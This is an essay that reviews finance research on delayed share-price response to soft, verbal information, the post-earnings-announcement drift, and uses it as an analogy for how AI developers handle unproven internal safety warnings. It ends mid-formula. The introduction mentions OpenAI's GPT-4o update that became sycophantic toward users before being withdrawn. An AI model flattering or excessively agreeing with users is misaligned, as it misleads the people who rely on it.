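# Delayed market response to soft information as a model for how AI developers respond to unproven safety concerns

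## What are soft information and delayed price response?

Share prices do not always reflect public information at once. Since the late 1960s, accounting researchers have studied what happens after a company reports profits above or below what investors expected, and many have found that the price keeps moving in the direction of the news for weeks. Some studies find that the lag is longest when the news is in a report's wording rather than its figures. AI developers, the companies that train and release advanced AI models, receive similar news when their own staff give warnings about a model that are based on judgement rather than proof. Research on slow share prices may help explain why developers can be slow to act on such warnings, but no published study appears to test the comparison directly. The market findings rest on decades of price data, but applying them to AI developers is inference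 by analogy.

Two remarks illustrate the comparison. *What Executives Are Really Saying When They Dodge Questions* (Overfelt, 2021) recounts a May 2020 earnings call on which a questioner asked Rodney Sacks, chief executive of the drinks company Monster Beverage, about a new and potentially large rival in energy drinks. Sacks replied that the company had short-term and long-term plans, that it would be inappropriate to disclose them, and "rest assured, we do have plans." OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports the other remark, in which some expert testers indicated that an update to the GPT-4o model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days. The testers were experienced model designers who spend time with each new model before launch to catch what automated tests might miss, an exercise OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".

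Each remark carries some information but also has a possible innocent explanation. Overfelt reports that executives tend to dodge questions when performance has been poor, but also when competition is fierce and the answer would help a rival. Sacks may have had no good response to the newcomer, or he may have had one and wanted to keep it secret. Similarly, a tester's unease may be the first sign of a real fault, or the tester may just dislike the model's new tone.

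Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2019), in *Non-answers during conference calls*, used phrase matching on about two million question-and-answer pairs from 2002 to 2015 and found that managers gave non-answers to about 11% of questions. Most were refusals ("we do not disclose these numbers"). In others, managers claimed not to know, and in a smaller group they postponed answering until after the call.

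### Hard and soft information

The standard definitions come from a survey of the finance literature, Liberti and Petersen's *Information* (2019). Hard information is quantitative, easy to store and possible to transmit in impersonal ways, and its content does not depend on how someone collected it. Reported earnings of $1.20 a share are hard information because the figure means the same whether an analyst who has followed the company for ten years reads it or a trading program processes the company's data for the first time. Soft information is expressed in words, tone or judgement, and it loses content when reduced to a number.

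Bank lending is the textbook case of soft information. *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein, 2000) describes a loan officer who has worked with the president of a small company and come to believe that the president is honest, prudent and hardworking. This belief may be well founded, and it bears directly on whether the bank will be repaid, but the officer cannot document it unambiguously in a report to superiors. A mortgage application is different because the officer's superiors can assess the borrower's income from the last few tax returns without relying on the person who gathered them.

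Soft information can become harder, at a price. Demers and Vega, in *Soft Information in Earnings Announcements*, put more than 20,000 company press releases from 1998 to 2006 through Diction, a program that counts words from fixed lists. It produces a score for net optimism:

net optimism = (praise + satisfaction + inspiration) − (blame + hardship + denial)

Each term is the number of words from that list per hundred words of text. A cheerful Home Depot release from November 2005 scored about 3.4, and a National Steel release from January 2001, which reported a quarterly loss of $83.4 million, scored about −1.8. The scores put the two releases in the right order and let a researcher compare thousands more, but they leave out the reasons for each company's results. National Steel's managers cited imports, a slowing economy and energy costs. A reader who knew the steel trade could have used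 that explanation to judge whether the troubles would last, but could not have judged this from the score alone.

Gow and colleagues had the same difficulty with evasive answers. When they tested their program on 500 hand-classified responses, it caught 79% of the non-answers, but about two in five of the responses it flagged were false alarms. It also cannot detect when an executive answers a different question from the one asked. The 11% figure is therefore a hard measure of soft information, and it includes errors that a person listening to a single call might not make.

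### Not numerical, not public, not verifiable

Some writers define soft information differently from Liberti and Petersen. Stein calls information soft when only the person who produced it can directly verify it. In an interview with Chipman (2016), the accounting professor Iván Marinovic reserves "hard" for information that a company has paid to make credible, for instance by hiring an auditor. By that definition, accounts receivable and asset write-downs can be soft even though they appear in the accounts as numbers, because they depend on a manager's estimates. *Costly Information Processing* (2008) bases the distinction on effort, treating soft information as harder to process than quantitative information.

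These usages overlap, but they conflate three properties that can occur separately. Information may be non-numerical, private, or unverifiable, meaning that the person who receives it cannot check whether it is true. A write-down is numerical and public, but outsiders have a hard time checking it. An AI developer's unpublished score on a safety test is numerical and private, but any colleague with access can check it by running the test again. Sacks's answer about his plans was verbal and public, since everyone on the call heard it at the same moment.

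Treating access to information as a separate question matters most in the comparison with AI developers. Research on drift concerns information that is already public, so lack of access cannot explain a slow price response. When a company does nothing about an engineer's warning, a simpler possible explanation is that the decision-makers never heard it.

Verifiability also depends on time. If a chief executive sounds confident about demand on an earnings call and sales then fall for two quarters, investors have a loose test of that confidence. Demers and Vega, however, hold that the tone of a press release cannot be verified even after the fact. They treat it as a form of cheap talk, the economists' term for a message that costs nothing to send and cannot be checked. They are right about any single statement, because a manager whose optimism proved wrong may have been sincere but unlucky.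 Over many quarters, though, investors can compare a manager's tone with the company's results. Demers and Vega suggest that such repeated dealings, with a reputation at stake, may be enough to keep managers' language informative.

An unverifiable concern is a warning whose truth the person receiving it cannot check by the time a decision is due. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer says that a new model seems too eager to agree with people who are upset. If nobody has yet built a test for that behaviour, a manager who must approve the release on Thursday cannot find out by then whether the engineer is right. The engineer's remark is also soft and private. A month later, somebody may have written a test that turns the same concern into a number anyone at the company can reproduce.

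### Earnings surprise, abnormal return and drift

Companies listed on American stock exchanges report their earnings every quarter. The report usually comes as a press release with figures and commentary, and managers then typically hold a conference call and take questions from analysts. What moves the price is the part of the report that investors did not already expect. The earnings surprise is the gap between the earnings a company reports and the earnings people expected, and to compare surprises across companies researchers divide it by a measure of how large such gaps usually are:

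SUE = (A − E) / σ

Here SUE is standardised unexpected earnings, A is actual earnings per share, E is expected earnings per share, and σ is the standard deviation of the company's past forecast errors. Dividing by σ makes a ten-cent surprise count for more at a company whose earnings analysts normally predict to the cent than at one whose earnings swing widely. For E, Demers and Vega use either earnings from the same quarter a year before or the median analyst forecast. The textbook chapter *Post-earnings announcement drift* describes an alternative from Bernard and Thomas's 1989 study, which divides the gap between actual and expected earnings by the absolute size of the earnings.

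Words can surprise too. Demers and Vega take the net optimism of a company's previous release as what investors expected, subtract it from the score of the new release, and standardise the difference:

SNetOpt = (ΔNetOpt − μ) / σ

In this formula, ΔNetOpt is the change in NetOpt since the previous quarter, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of such changes across all companies in the sample. Both surprises are now in standard deviations, so a researcher can put them in one equation and estimate how strongly the price responds to each.

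The response itself needs a benchmark, since a share may rise simply because the whole market is rising. An abnormal return is a share's return minus the return of a comparable benchmark over the same period. Demers and Vega's benchmark is a group of companies of similar size and with a similar ratio of book value to market value. Adding up the daily differences gives the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR:

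AR(t) = R(t) − B(t)

CAR(a, b) = AR(a) + AR(a+1) + … + AR(b)

R(t) is the share's return on day t, B(t) is the benchmark's, and the sum runs from day a to day b, where day 0 is the day of the announcement. Some researchers compound the returns instead of adding them. *Long-run Event Studies* notes that this choice makes little difference over short periods but a large difference over long ones.

Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share, and their past errors have a standard deviation of $0.10. The company reports $1.20, so the standardised surprise is (1.20 − 1.00) / 0.10 = 2. From the day before the announcement to the day after, the share's daily returns add up to 3.5% and the benchmark's to 0.5%, so the cumulative abnormal return is 3%. Over days 2 to 62, the share's returns add up to 5% and the benchmark's to 3%. This further abnormal return of 2% is in the same direction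 as the news and comes after the news was public.

The further 2% is drift, the continued movement of a price in the direction of news after the news is public. Drift after an earnings report is called post-earnings-announcement drift. The total abnormal return in the example is 5%, so the delayed share is 2/5, or 40%. Demers and Vega use a ratio of this kind to compare how quickly prices respond to the figures and to the wording. For each, they estimate how far a given surprise moves the price after the announcement and divide that by how far it moves the price over the whole period. A larger ratio means a slower response, even where the total response is small.

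A 2% move in one company's shares could easily be chance, so researchers sort companies by earnings surprise, usually into ten groups, and average the returns within each group. *A Review of the Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift* (Fink, 2020) reports that in early studies, shares with the best news gained about 2% against the benchmark over the 60 trading days after the announcement, and shares with the worst news lost about as much. However, *PEAD.txt* (Meursault, Liang and colleagues, 2022) puts the classic effect close to zero in recent years.

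The pattern is puzzling because it conflicts with the efficient market hypothesis, which in its usual form holds that prices reflect all public information immediately. If that were true, nobody could expect to profit by buying the invented company's shares on day 2. Drift is a description of prices, and underreaction is an interpretation of it, in which investors changed their minds by less than the evidence warranted, so later changes tended to go the same way. If the share had instead lagged its benchmark by 2% over days 2 to 62, losing most of its first gain, the natural interpretation would be overreaction.

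### What it means for a company to update

A price changes when people trade, so a price movement reflects both a belief and an action. Inside a company, beliefs can change without changing what the company does. Suppose the managers responsible for a release think it has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, and a colleague's warning raises their estimate to 6%. If the company delays a release only when the chance exceeds 10%, its decision threshold, it still releases the model on the planned day. The managers took the warning seriously, but people outside the company can't tell them apart from managers who ignored it.

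A company may also add a test because the test is cheap, or because staff are upset, even though no senior person thinks the danger is greater than before. "The company updated" can therefore mean that its decision-makers have changed their beliefs, or that the company has changed what it does, such as by delaying a release, adding a test, or monitoring the model more closely once people are using it. Release dates and published test reports are evidence of action, but evidence of belief is scarcer and usually has to come from internal messages, testimony, or an account the company gives afterwards.

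With that distinction in place, the proposed correspondence between a market and an AI developer looks like this:

| | Share market | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The wording of an earnings release, or a manager's answer on a call | A staff member's judgement that a model behaves wrongly or unsafely |
| Receiver | Investors who can trade the share | The people who decide whether and how to release the model |
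| Response | A change in price, measured as an abnormal return | A changed belief about the risk, or a changed action such as a delay, an added test or closer monitoring |
| Later outcome | Earnings in the following quarters | Later test results, and the model's behaviour in use |

In a market, delay is the share of the price response that comes after the announcement. For an AI developer, it would be the time between someone voicing a concern and a change in the decision-makers' beliefs or the company's conduct. The counterpart of price drift would be a series of steps in one direction, such as an extra test, then a restricted release, then a withdrawal, with nothing new learned between them. If users complain in the meantime, the later steps may be a prompt response to those complaints rather than a slow response to the original warning.

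## Do markets absorb soft information slowly?

The comparison with AI developers assumes that market prices take longer to reflect words than numbers. Studies of company reports from 1998 to 2019 mostly support this assumption. Newer studies are more mixed. They find that prices drift after some kinds of text and partly reverse after others, and that these movements are small except in the shares of the smallest companies.

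### Drift after earnings numbers

Researchers first found that share prices drift after numerical news, in this case earnings. *Post-earnings announcement drift* traces the discovery to a 1968 study by Ray Ball and Philip Brown. In 1989 Victor Bernard and Jacob Thomas estimated that an investor could have earned an abnormal return of about 18% a year by buying the shares with the best earnings surprises and selling short those with the worst. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls. In 1990 they found that 25–30% of the drift occurred around the companies' later earnings announcements, which suggests that investors corrected part of their error when the next figures arrived.

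This kind of drift has since almost vanished from larger companies' shares. Martineau (2022), in *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift*, examined 312,462 earnings announcements from 1984 to 2019 with at least one analyst forecast. He ranked the surprises from 1 to 10 and estimated how much the abnormal return changed with each step up the ranking, first over the announcement day and the day after, then over days 2 to 60. He separately analyzed microcaps, which are companies with a market value below the 20th percentile for New York Stock Exchange companies.

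Abnormal return per step in the surprise ranking, in per cent (figures in brackets are statistically indistinguishable from zero):

| Period | Larger companies, days 0–1 | Larger companies, days 2–60 | Microcaps, days 0–1 | Microcaps, days 2–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1990 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1991–1995 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1996–2000 | 0.6 | (0.1) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2001–2005 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
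| 2006–2010 | 1.2 | (−0.1) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 2011–2015 | 1.1 | (0.0) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2016–2019 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.0 | (0.2) |

In 1984–1990, about 60% of the price response for larger companies came after the first two days (0.3 out of 0.5). From 2006, their shares showed no measurable delayed response, and in 2016–2019 prices slightly reversed their initial move. The delay lasted longer in microcaps, where about a quarter of the response still came after the first two days in 2011–2015. Earlier leaks don't explain the change, because Martineau found that price movements in the 60 days before announcements had also weakened.

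Microcaps account for only about 3% of the American market's value but about 60% of its listed companies. A study that gives every company equal weight can therefore find drift that hardly exists in the companies that make up most of the market's value. Chordia, Goyal and colleagues (2009), in *Liquidity and Post Earnings Announcement Drift*, found a similar gap between liquid and illiquid shares. Buying shares after good earnings surprises and shorting them after bad ones returned 0.04% a month in the most liquid shares and 2.43% in the least liquid, where trading costs would have taken most or all of the profit.

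Some researchers still dispute that drift has disappeared. UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Post-Earnings Announcement Drift a Thing?* describes two papers, accepted for publication in 2025, that found drift persists, and a reply by the finance professor Avanidhar Subrahmanyam. He rebuilt the drift strategy from one of the papers using American data from February 2001 to December 2024. The strategy's average return had a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 2.18 with microcaps included and 1.43 without them. Researchers usually look for a value of about 2. The result is consistent with Martineau's much bigger sample, in which the drift faded period by period, but it doesn't prove that drift is zero in larger companies, and the gap between 2.18 and 1.43 is not large.

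### Evidence that words take longer

The early studies of text appeared at about the time when price drift after numerical news was fading. In *Costly Information Processing*, Joseph Engelberg found that the wording of earnings news helped to predict returns even after he controlled for the figures, especially at longer horizons. He used a program that identifies how the words in a sentence depend on one another, and found that investors seemed to have the most trouble with language about good fundamentals and future performance.

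Demers and Vega tested whether prices absorb tone more slowly than earnings by comparing the delayed share of the price response to each. They used two word lists on each of two samples. One sample had 21,580 announcements and measured earnings surprises against the previous year's figures, and the other had 13,907 and used analysts' forecasts. The delayed share was larger for tone in three of the four tests, and the difference was statistically significant in both tests that used analysts' forecasts. This is decent evidence that prices absorbed tone more slowly than earnings from 1998 to 2006, but they were still slow to absorb earnings figures for most of that period.

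The trading results also varied with company size. In small companies, a strategy that used earnings surprises alone earned about 12% a year, and one that required tone and earnings to agree earned 16.4%. In medium-sized companies, the figures were 6.8% and 8.4%. Investors did respond to tone on the same day. They responded more strongly when the accounts were a poor guide to the business, as at many technology companies, and when more analysts followed the company and could question management.

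Meursault and colleagues report the largest estimate of price drift after words, based on 85,160 earnings calls by 4,701 companies from 2010 to 2019. Their surprise score, SUE.txt, uses past price movements to determine which words count as news, and does not use the reported earnings figure.

They begin by counting the 1,000 most common single words and the 1,000 most common two-word phrases. They count separately in the managers' presentation and in the questions and answers, which gives 4,000 counts for each call. Every number in the text becomes a # sign, so the program can register that a company reported a loss but not how big the loss was. Each count enters the model as

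x = log(1 + count)

which makes the second use of a word add less than the first.

They then label each past call as high, flat or low according to the share's abnormal return on the day, with about a third of the calls in each group. A logistic regression learns a weight for every word and phrase, and uses the word counts to estimate how likely each label is. With 4,000 weights, the model could easily fit coincidences, such as a rare word that appeared in two calls just before big price rises. To limit this, the researchers add a penalty that keeps the weights small and sets many to zero.

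Finally, they apply the model to new calls. They refit it every quarter on the previous eight quarters and use it only on calls from the following quarter, so it never scores a call that it has learned from. The score is

SUE.txt = log-odds(high) − log-odds(low)

where log-odds are a logarithmic measure of how probable an outcome is. The score is positive if the wording resembles that of calls on days when shares rose, and negative if it resembles that of calls on days when they fell.

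The model gave a high score to one paragraph of a 2017 call by the lubricant maker WD-40, mainly because managers twice used the word "strong", once about sales in Canada and once about sales in Asia. It gave a legal disclaimer from another company's call a score of zero. As a check, a research assistant read 100 paragraphs, half of which the model had rated as very surprising and half as not surprising at all. The assistant agreed with the model on 68%, against the 50% expected by chance. The method is cruder than having a person read the call. It also learns what counts as news from same-day price movements, so it gives no weight to phrases that investors always overlook on the day, even if those phrases matter a great deal for later profits.

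To measure drift, Meursault and colleagues sorted companies into fifths by score, bought the top fifth after the call and shorted the bottom fifth. After 63 trading days this portfolio had gained 2.87%, against 1.54% for a similar one built on ordinary earnings surprises. After 252 trading days (about a year), the text portfolio had gained 8.01% and the earnings portfolio 4.63%. Counting negative words produced a drift of only 1.11% over 63 days, so the size of the drift depends heavily on how researchers score the text.

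The timing also fits the idea that investors take in numbers first. On the day of the call, a numbers-only model separated high-return from low-return shares by 3.8%, and a text-only model by 2.5%. Over the following year, drift was nearly twice as large for the text model as for the numbers model. A strategy based on ordinary earnings surprises outperformed the text strategy over the first 32 days but underperformed it over 63 days.

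Drift after both text and numbers was smaller in the second half of the sample, although the one-year drift after text never fell below 3.4%. These averages weight each company equally.

### Evidence against a general rule

Other studies find that prices absorb text quickly or overreact to it. *Extracting the Structure of Press Releases for Predicting Earnings Announcement Returns* (Wu, Akin and colleagues, 2025) examines 138,676 press releases from 2005 to 2023, nearly all issued while the market was closed. It uses language models, including one trained on financial text, to predict a return from each release. The text explained about as much of the price movement on the announcement day as the earnings surprise did, though the two together explained only 4.4% of the variation between shares.

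They then tested whether an investor could still profit after trading began. At 9:45 a.m., 15 minutes after the opening, an imaginary investor bought shares with good text and good earnings, shorted shares with bad text and bad earnings, and closed all positions at 4 p.m. The strategy lost 0.04% to 0.07% a day, or about 0.5% a day after full trading costs. Wu and colleagues conclude that prices fully reflect the content of press releases at the opening. Their test supports only the narrower claim that no easy profit remained during the rest of that day. It cannot detect drift over the following weeks, because the investor closed every position the same day.

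A second paper from much the same team looks at those weeks. To separate what a company's earnings call repeated from what it added, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What is Repeated and Novel in Earnings Disclosures Using Optimal Transport*, paired each press release with the questions and answers from the call. Their sample covered 100,570 company-quarters from 2009 to 2023.

Optimal transport is a mathematical method for matching two collections, here of paragraphs, so that the total difference in meaning between matched paragraphs is as small as possible. It optimizes all the matches together, so several answers on a call can share one paragraph of the press release. The researchers ran the matching in both directions and counted two paragraphs as shared content only if each was among the other's best matches and their meanings were similar enough. About 80% of press-release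 paragraphs had a counterpart on the call, but only 50–60% of call paragraphs had one in the release.

Before this separation, the study found that neither the press release nor the call as a whole predicted larger companies' returns over days 2 to 61. Among microcaps, a one-standard-deviation increase in the press-release score was associated with a fall of 0.59% over those days, and the same increase in the call score with a rise of 0.72%. Prices of very small companies therefore partly reversed after press releases but kept moving in the same direction after calls.

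Among larger companies, drift appeared only for content unique to the call. Each standard deviation increase in the score for that content was followed by a further 0.22% gain in the share price over days 2 to 61. Such content tended to concern growth, costs and forecasts. In one example from February 2023, an analyst asked Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, how the Mac would fare in a shrinking personal computer market. Cook expected a rough short term but a good position in the long run, because Apple's market share was low.

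In the full sample, the study's estimates imply that about 30% of the price response to unique call content came after the first two days. The earnings surprise produced no measurable late response. This is the clearest recent evidence that investors absorb some words more slowly than numbers. However, unique content was only one of several kinds of content the researchers tested, and its estimate for larger companies only narrowly meets the usual standard of significance. The whole model explains just 0.03% of the variation in those companies' later returns, so the effect would not be visible in a single share.

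The same feature of managers' language can have different effects after good and bad news. In *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often speakers on 105,642 earnings calls used the passive voice, as in "the forecast was revised" instead of "we revised the forecast". Among the companies with the best earnings surprises, the average return on the day was 4.38% for those whose speakers used the passive least and 2.74% for those whose speakers used it most.

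After bad earnings news, passive wording made no difference on the day, but each standard deviation increase in it was associated with a further loss of 0.41% over days 2 to 61. Tao and colleagues suggest that investors concentrated on the poor figures and missed the wording. They also say the discount after good news fully reversed over the next quarter. The evidence for this is weaker, because the estimate is statistically significant only by a loose standard and their coefficients imply almost no later movement for companies with good news.

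#### News articles and the placebo

The most direct challenge to the premise comes from a study of news coverage. In *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 4.57 million articles from 2023 to 2026, covering about 3,000 American shares, into 17 types. They then grouped the articles by company, day and type into about 1.68 million events. They conclude that "markets underreact to numbers and overreact to stories", roughly the opposite of the premise.

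Their main contribution is a placebo. Over the period they studied, most shares fell behind the benchmark whether or not they were in the news. In small companies with neutral coverage, the shortfall was 0.92% over the month after publication. Without a correction, this general decline would look like a reversal after good news and like drift after bad news. The researchers therefore took 364,405 events with neutral coverage, averaged the abnormal returns that followed them, and subtracted the average for companies of similar size:

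adjusted drift = s × (AR − b)

Here, s is +1 for good news and −1 for bad news, AR is the share's abnormal return over the period, and b is the average abnormal return for neutral events. If a small company's abnormal return is −0.92% after a good story and b is also −0.92%, the adjusted drift is zero. The researchers also showed how results can mislead without the placebo. Betting against the news after small companies' product launches and partnerships seemed to earn 15.8% a year, about the same as the 15.9% from shorting every small company in the news, whatever the story.

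The adjusted movements over days 6 to 20 are small:

| Type of news | Adjusted drift, all articles | First reports only | Significant after correction for testing 17 types? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends and other payouts | +0.35% | +0.33% | Yes |
| Earnings | +0.22% | +0.11% | Yes |
| Company forecasts | +0.13% | +0.06% | No |
| Analysts' actions | +0.10% | +0.07% | Borderline |
| Leadership | −0.18% | −0.14% | Borderline |
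| Product launches | −0.18% | −0.18% | Borderline |
| Wider economy | −0.34% | −0.26% | Yes |

Some of these estimates depend on the baseline. When the researchers compared each type of news only with neutral articles of the same type, the drift after payouts shrank and the result for product launches crossed zero. The estimates for earnings, leadership and the wider economy hardly changed. The differences between types may also look cleaner than they are, because an earlier pilot study had used price behaviour to help decide which types to keep, merge or drop.

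The study also has commercial ties. Two of its authors work at Zanista AI, which develops the news feed behind the data, and the paper gives a contact address for access to the feed. A third works at Increase Alpha, the company behind an AI trading system. The paper is more than an advertisement, since it reports several pieces of evidence against easy profits, including the comparison with shorting every small company. But nobody outside these companies seems to have repeated the work on a different set of articles.

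The contrast between numbers and stories also has a problem. Kargarzadeh and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each earnings article was positive or negative, instead of measuring the earnings surprise. The drift they found therefore follows the sentiment of the article, and some of it may be a slow response to managers' explanations or analysts' comments. This may explain why their result differs from Martineau's, and it weakens the claim that investors are slow to respond to numbers as such.

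In the same data, investors responded quickly to some claims they could not yet check. On the day of a rumour, the share moved 0.36% on average in the direction of the rumour. It moved 0.09% the other way before the next ordinary report of the same type, and by only 0.01% on the day of that report. Part of the first movement may have come before the rumour, since journalists also write about shares that are already moving, but these investors clearly did not wait for confirmation. After rumours of mergers and takeovers, prices later fell by more than they had gained.

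### What might reconcile the results

The source of the text may explain some of the differences. A company chooses what to leave out of its own press release, but analysts on a call can ask about what is missing. Investors could plausibly overreact to promotional text and underreact to probing questions. Kargarzadeh and colleagues found that 96–97% of coverage of launches and partnerships was positive, and that prices reversed most after stories from press-release services. But Demers and Vega found that prices drifted in response to the tone of press releases, so the type of document can't explain all of the differences.

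Whether the content is new seems to matter more. Wu and colleagues found drift in larger companies only after removing what the call repeated from the press release. They cite a similar result: *The Inefficient Pricing of News* (Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) found that news predicted returns much better after stale and expected content was removed. A study that scores a whole document mixes old material with new and can miss a slow response to the new part. But researchers who divide text in more ways get more chances to find a pattern by luck, so it would help if another team repeated the optimal-transport result on new data.

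Company size and period account for much of the rest. In the 2026 study of press releases and calls, a one-standard-deviation difference in the question-and-answer score was associated with drift of 0.21% across all companies. If scores follow a bell curve, companies in the top and bottom fifths differ by about 2.8 standard deviations, so the drift between them would be roughly 0.6%. Meursault and colleagues found 2.87% over a similar number of days. The figures are not strictly comparable, because their sample ended four years earlier and they scored the managers' presentation as well as the answers. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat the larger estimate as typical of markets today.

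Much of the newer evidence also comes from one group. Martineau co-wrote both papers led by Wu and the study of passive language, and the three papers use overlapping data. Their agreement with his earlier work is therefore weaker support than agreement from separate teams would be.

On present evidence, investors appear slow to absorb new, forward-looking answers that managers give under questioning, although most of the response still comes within two days. The claim that markets absorb soft information slowly in general is too broad.

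### What employees know

Most of this text comes from managers, analysts and journalists. An AI developer's engineers are more like the employees who review their employers on the website Glassdoor. *Crowdsourced Employer Reviews and Stock Returns* (Green, Huang and colleagues, 2019) found that companies with improving ratings later earned higher returns than companies with falling ones. The effect came mainly from reviews by current employees. Changes in ratings also helped predict the next quarter's earnings surprise, which suggests that staff had noticed something about the business before it appeared in the accounts. Investors could have read the reviews when they were posted, so the later returns look like a slow response to public information.

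In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2022) used the text of such reviews to predict corporate misconduct, and found that it improved predictions based on other observable features of a company. Misconduct is closer to a safety concern than profits are, but the study is more about what employees know than about how fast share prices respond. Both studies also pool the views of many employees, whereas a company that receives one engineer's warning must decide how much weight to give a single person's judgement.

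## Why do prices respond late?

Researchers have proposed at least five reasons why a share price might keep moving after news is public. Investors may miss the news or find it too much work to analyze. Each investor may understand only part of it. They may misjudge how strong the evidence is. They may doubt the manager who supplied it. Or nobody may have known at the time that this kind of news mattered, in which case the price was not wrong. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they differ on when the delay should be longest and whether anybody made a mistake.

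### Limited attention

Some investors may not see a report in time. *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2008) models a market in which some investors are distracted and trade as if the company had reported nothing. The attentive investors could in principle push the price to its correct level, but they stop short because doing so would require large, risky positions. The price moves part of the way on the day of the report and the rest of the way when the distracted investors catch up. More distraction should therefore make the first move smaller and the later one larger, with the same total.

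They tested this by comparing earnings announcements made on Fridays, when the weekend might distract investors, with those made on other days. Their sample had 143,583 announcements from January 1995 to June 2006, of which 8,166 came on a Friday. They left out earlier years because the databases often had the date wrong by a day, which could make a Thursday announcement look like a Friday one. They then measured the difference in returns between shares with very good and very bad earnings surprises. The immediate difference was about 15% smaller after Friday announcements than after others, and the later difference was about 70% larger. Roughly 60% of the response was delayed for Friday announcements, compared with roughly 40% for other days.

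Most of the extra Friday drift appeared only after about 30 trading days, so investors did not catch up on Monday morning. DellaVigna and Pollet suggest investors may not have realised they had missed a report until later news made them look at the company again.

Companies that report on Fridays may differ from other companies, which is a serious rival explanation for the Friday result. In *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, Vedrashko (2016) describes a test he ran with Roni Michaely and Amir Rubin. They compared Monday-to-Thursday announcements by companies that had ever announced on a Friday with those by companies that never had. Investors responded less to the companies that had. Among those companies, the response on Fridays was no different from the response on other days.

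DellaVigna and Pollet had anticipated the problem and controlled for company size and other factors. Vedrashko's comparison is more convincing because it works even if nobody knows which difference between the companies matters. Later accounts disagree about whether it eliminates the effect for earnings announcements. Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021) write in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?* that earnings announcements are the exception, whereas according to the abstract of a talk by Michaely at the Tinbergen Institute, the effect disappears for earnings too once each company is compared with itself. Either way, the Friday effect is weak evidence for inattention.

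Busy days are better evidence. Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2007), in *Driven to Distraction*, counted how many other companies reported earnings on the same day. They compared the tenth of shares with the best earnings surprises and the tenth with the worst, and measured the difference in abnormal returns between them:

| | Days with fewest reports | Days with most reports |
|---|---|---|
| Difference around the announcement | 7.07% | 5.67% |
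| Further difference over the next 60 days | 2.81% | 7.41% |
| Delayed share of the total | 28% | 57% |

The last row is approximate because it adds the two differences. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the day of the week, the month, company size and the number of analysts. Reports from unrelated industries distracted investors more than reports from the company's own industry did, perhaps because news about one film studio also helps investors think about another.

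A company partly chooses its reporting date, so an undetected difference between companies could also affect this result. But a rival explanation would have to account for both the smaller first move and the larger later one. There is also more direct evidence that people pay less attention on such days. A research roundup in IR Magazine's *Friday* (2014) reports that on busy days journalists write fewer stories about announcements and people download fewer company filings from EDGAR, the American regulator's online archive.

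#### Deciding not to look

Investors might also know that a report exists and decide that reading it isn't worth the effort. Banerjee, Breon-Drish and Engelberg (2020) model this choice in *Discussion of "disclosure processing costs, investors' information choice, and equity market outcomes"*. Some investors work through the report, while others skip it and try to infer its contents from the price. The price is an imperfect guide because people also trade for unrelated reasons, so it moves too little at first.

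Banerjee and colleagues doubt that cost explains why prices drift after earnings figures. They cite an estimate that between 1974 and 1986 a strategy of trading on this drift returned 4.5% in large companies and 9.9% in small ones, after trading costs. Calculating an earnings surprise was easy even then, so the effort investors saved was small compared with the returns they gave up.

A second objection to the cost model is that a large price jump on the day of the announcement predicts further movement in the same direction, as other researchers have found. In the model it should not, because investors who skip the report can still see the jump and interpret it correctly.

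The effort of reading is a more plausible explanation for slow responses to text, at least in the years when a person had to read it. If it is right, anything that suddenly makes reading easier should reduce drift straight away. Drift after the wording of earnings calls did shrink during the 2010s, as Meursault and colleagues found, but so did drift after the figures.

### News that spreads between people

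News can be public without every investor understanding all of it. In a 1999 model by Harrison Hong and Jeremy Stein, each investor can use only part of the available information, and the parts spread gradually among investors.

Suppose a report has implications for a company's sales, costs and debt, and each implication adds $1 to the value of a share. At first, each investor understands only one implication, with a third of investors understanding each. Everybody thinks the share is worth $1 more, so the price rises by $1. Once each investor has learned a second implication, the price has risen by $2, and when everybody understands all three, it has risen by the full $3.

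The delay depends on investors not using the price to work out what others know. Banerjee and colleagues show this with a model in which everyone reads the same report but each person's reading contains some random error. If investors go only by their own reading, the price moves by

P = κs, where κ = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_e²)

Here s is what the news is worth, σ_s² is the variance of such news, and σ_e² is the variance of individual investors' readings around the truth. If the two variances are equal, κ is one half and the price moves by only half of s. Each investor is right to be cautious about a single error-prone reading. But the errors would almost cancel out if averaged over thousands of investors, so investors together have much better information than the price reflects.

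This model predicts drift after both earnings surprises and price jumps, so it avoids one of the objections to the cost model. But it requires investors to keep ignoring what they could learn from the price about how others interpret the information.

The best-known test is *Bad News Travels Slowly*, a 2000 paper by Hong, Terence Lim and Stein. Comparing companies of similar size, they found that price trends lasted longer in those that few analysts followed, especially when the price had been falling. They reasoned that managers are keen to publicise good news themselves, but investors may need an analyst to tell them the bad news.

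The result fits gradual spread, but it also fits limited attention, since a company with few analysts probably gets less attention from everybody. The evidence from busy days is easier to interpret because the number of other reports changes from one quarter to the next while the company's analysts mostly stay the same. Gradual spread is also a less natural explanation for late responses to earnings figures, which everyone receives at once in a form that needs little interpretation. It better suits a long conference call, where one listener might notice a remark about costs and another might notice hesitation about demand.

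### Measuring how slowly people update

Both explanations imply that some people take a while to update their beliefs after news arrives. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, test for this using forecasts instead of prices. They compare each change in forecasters' average forecast with the error in the new average. If the average tends to be too low after it has risen and too high after it has fallen, forecasters as a group are updating too slowly.

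The regression is

x − F(t) = c + β[F(t) − F(t−1)] + error

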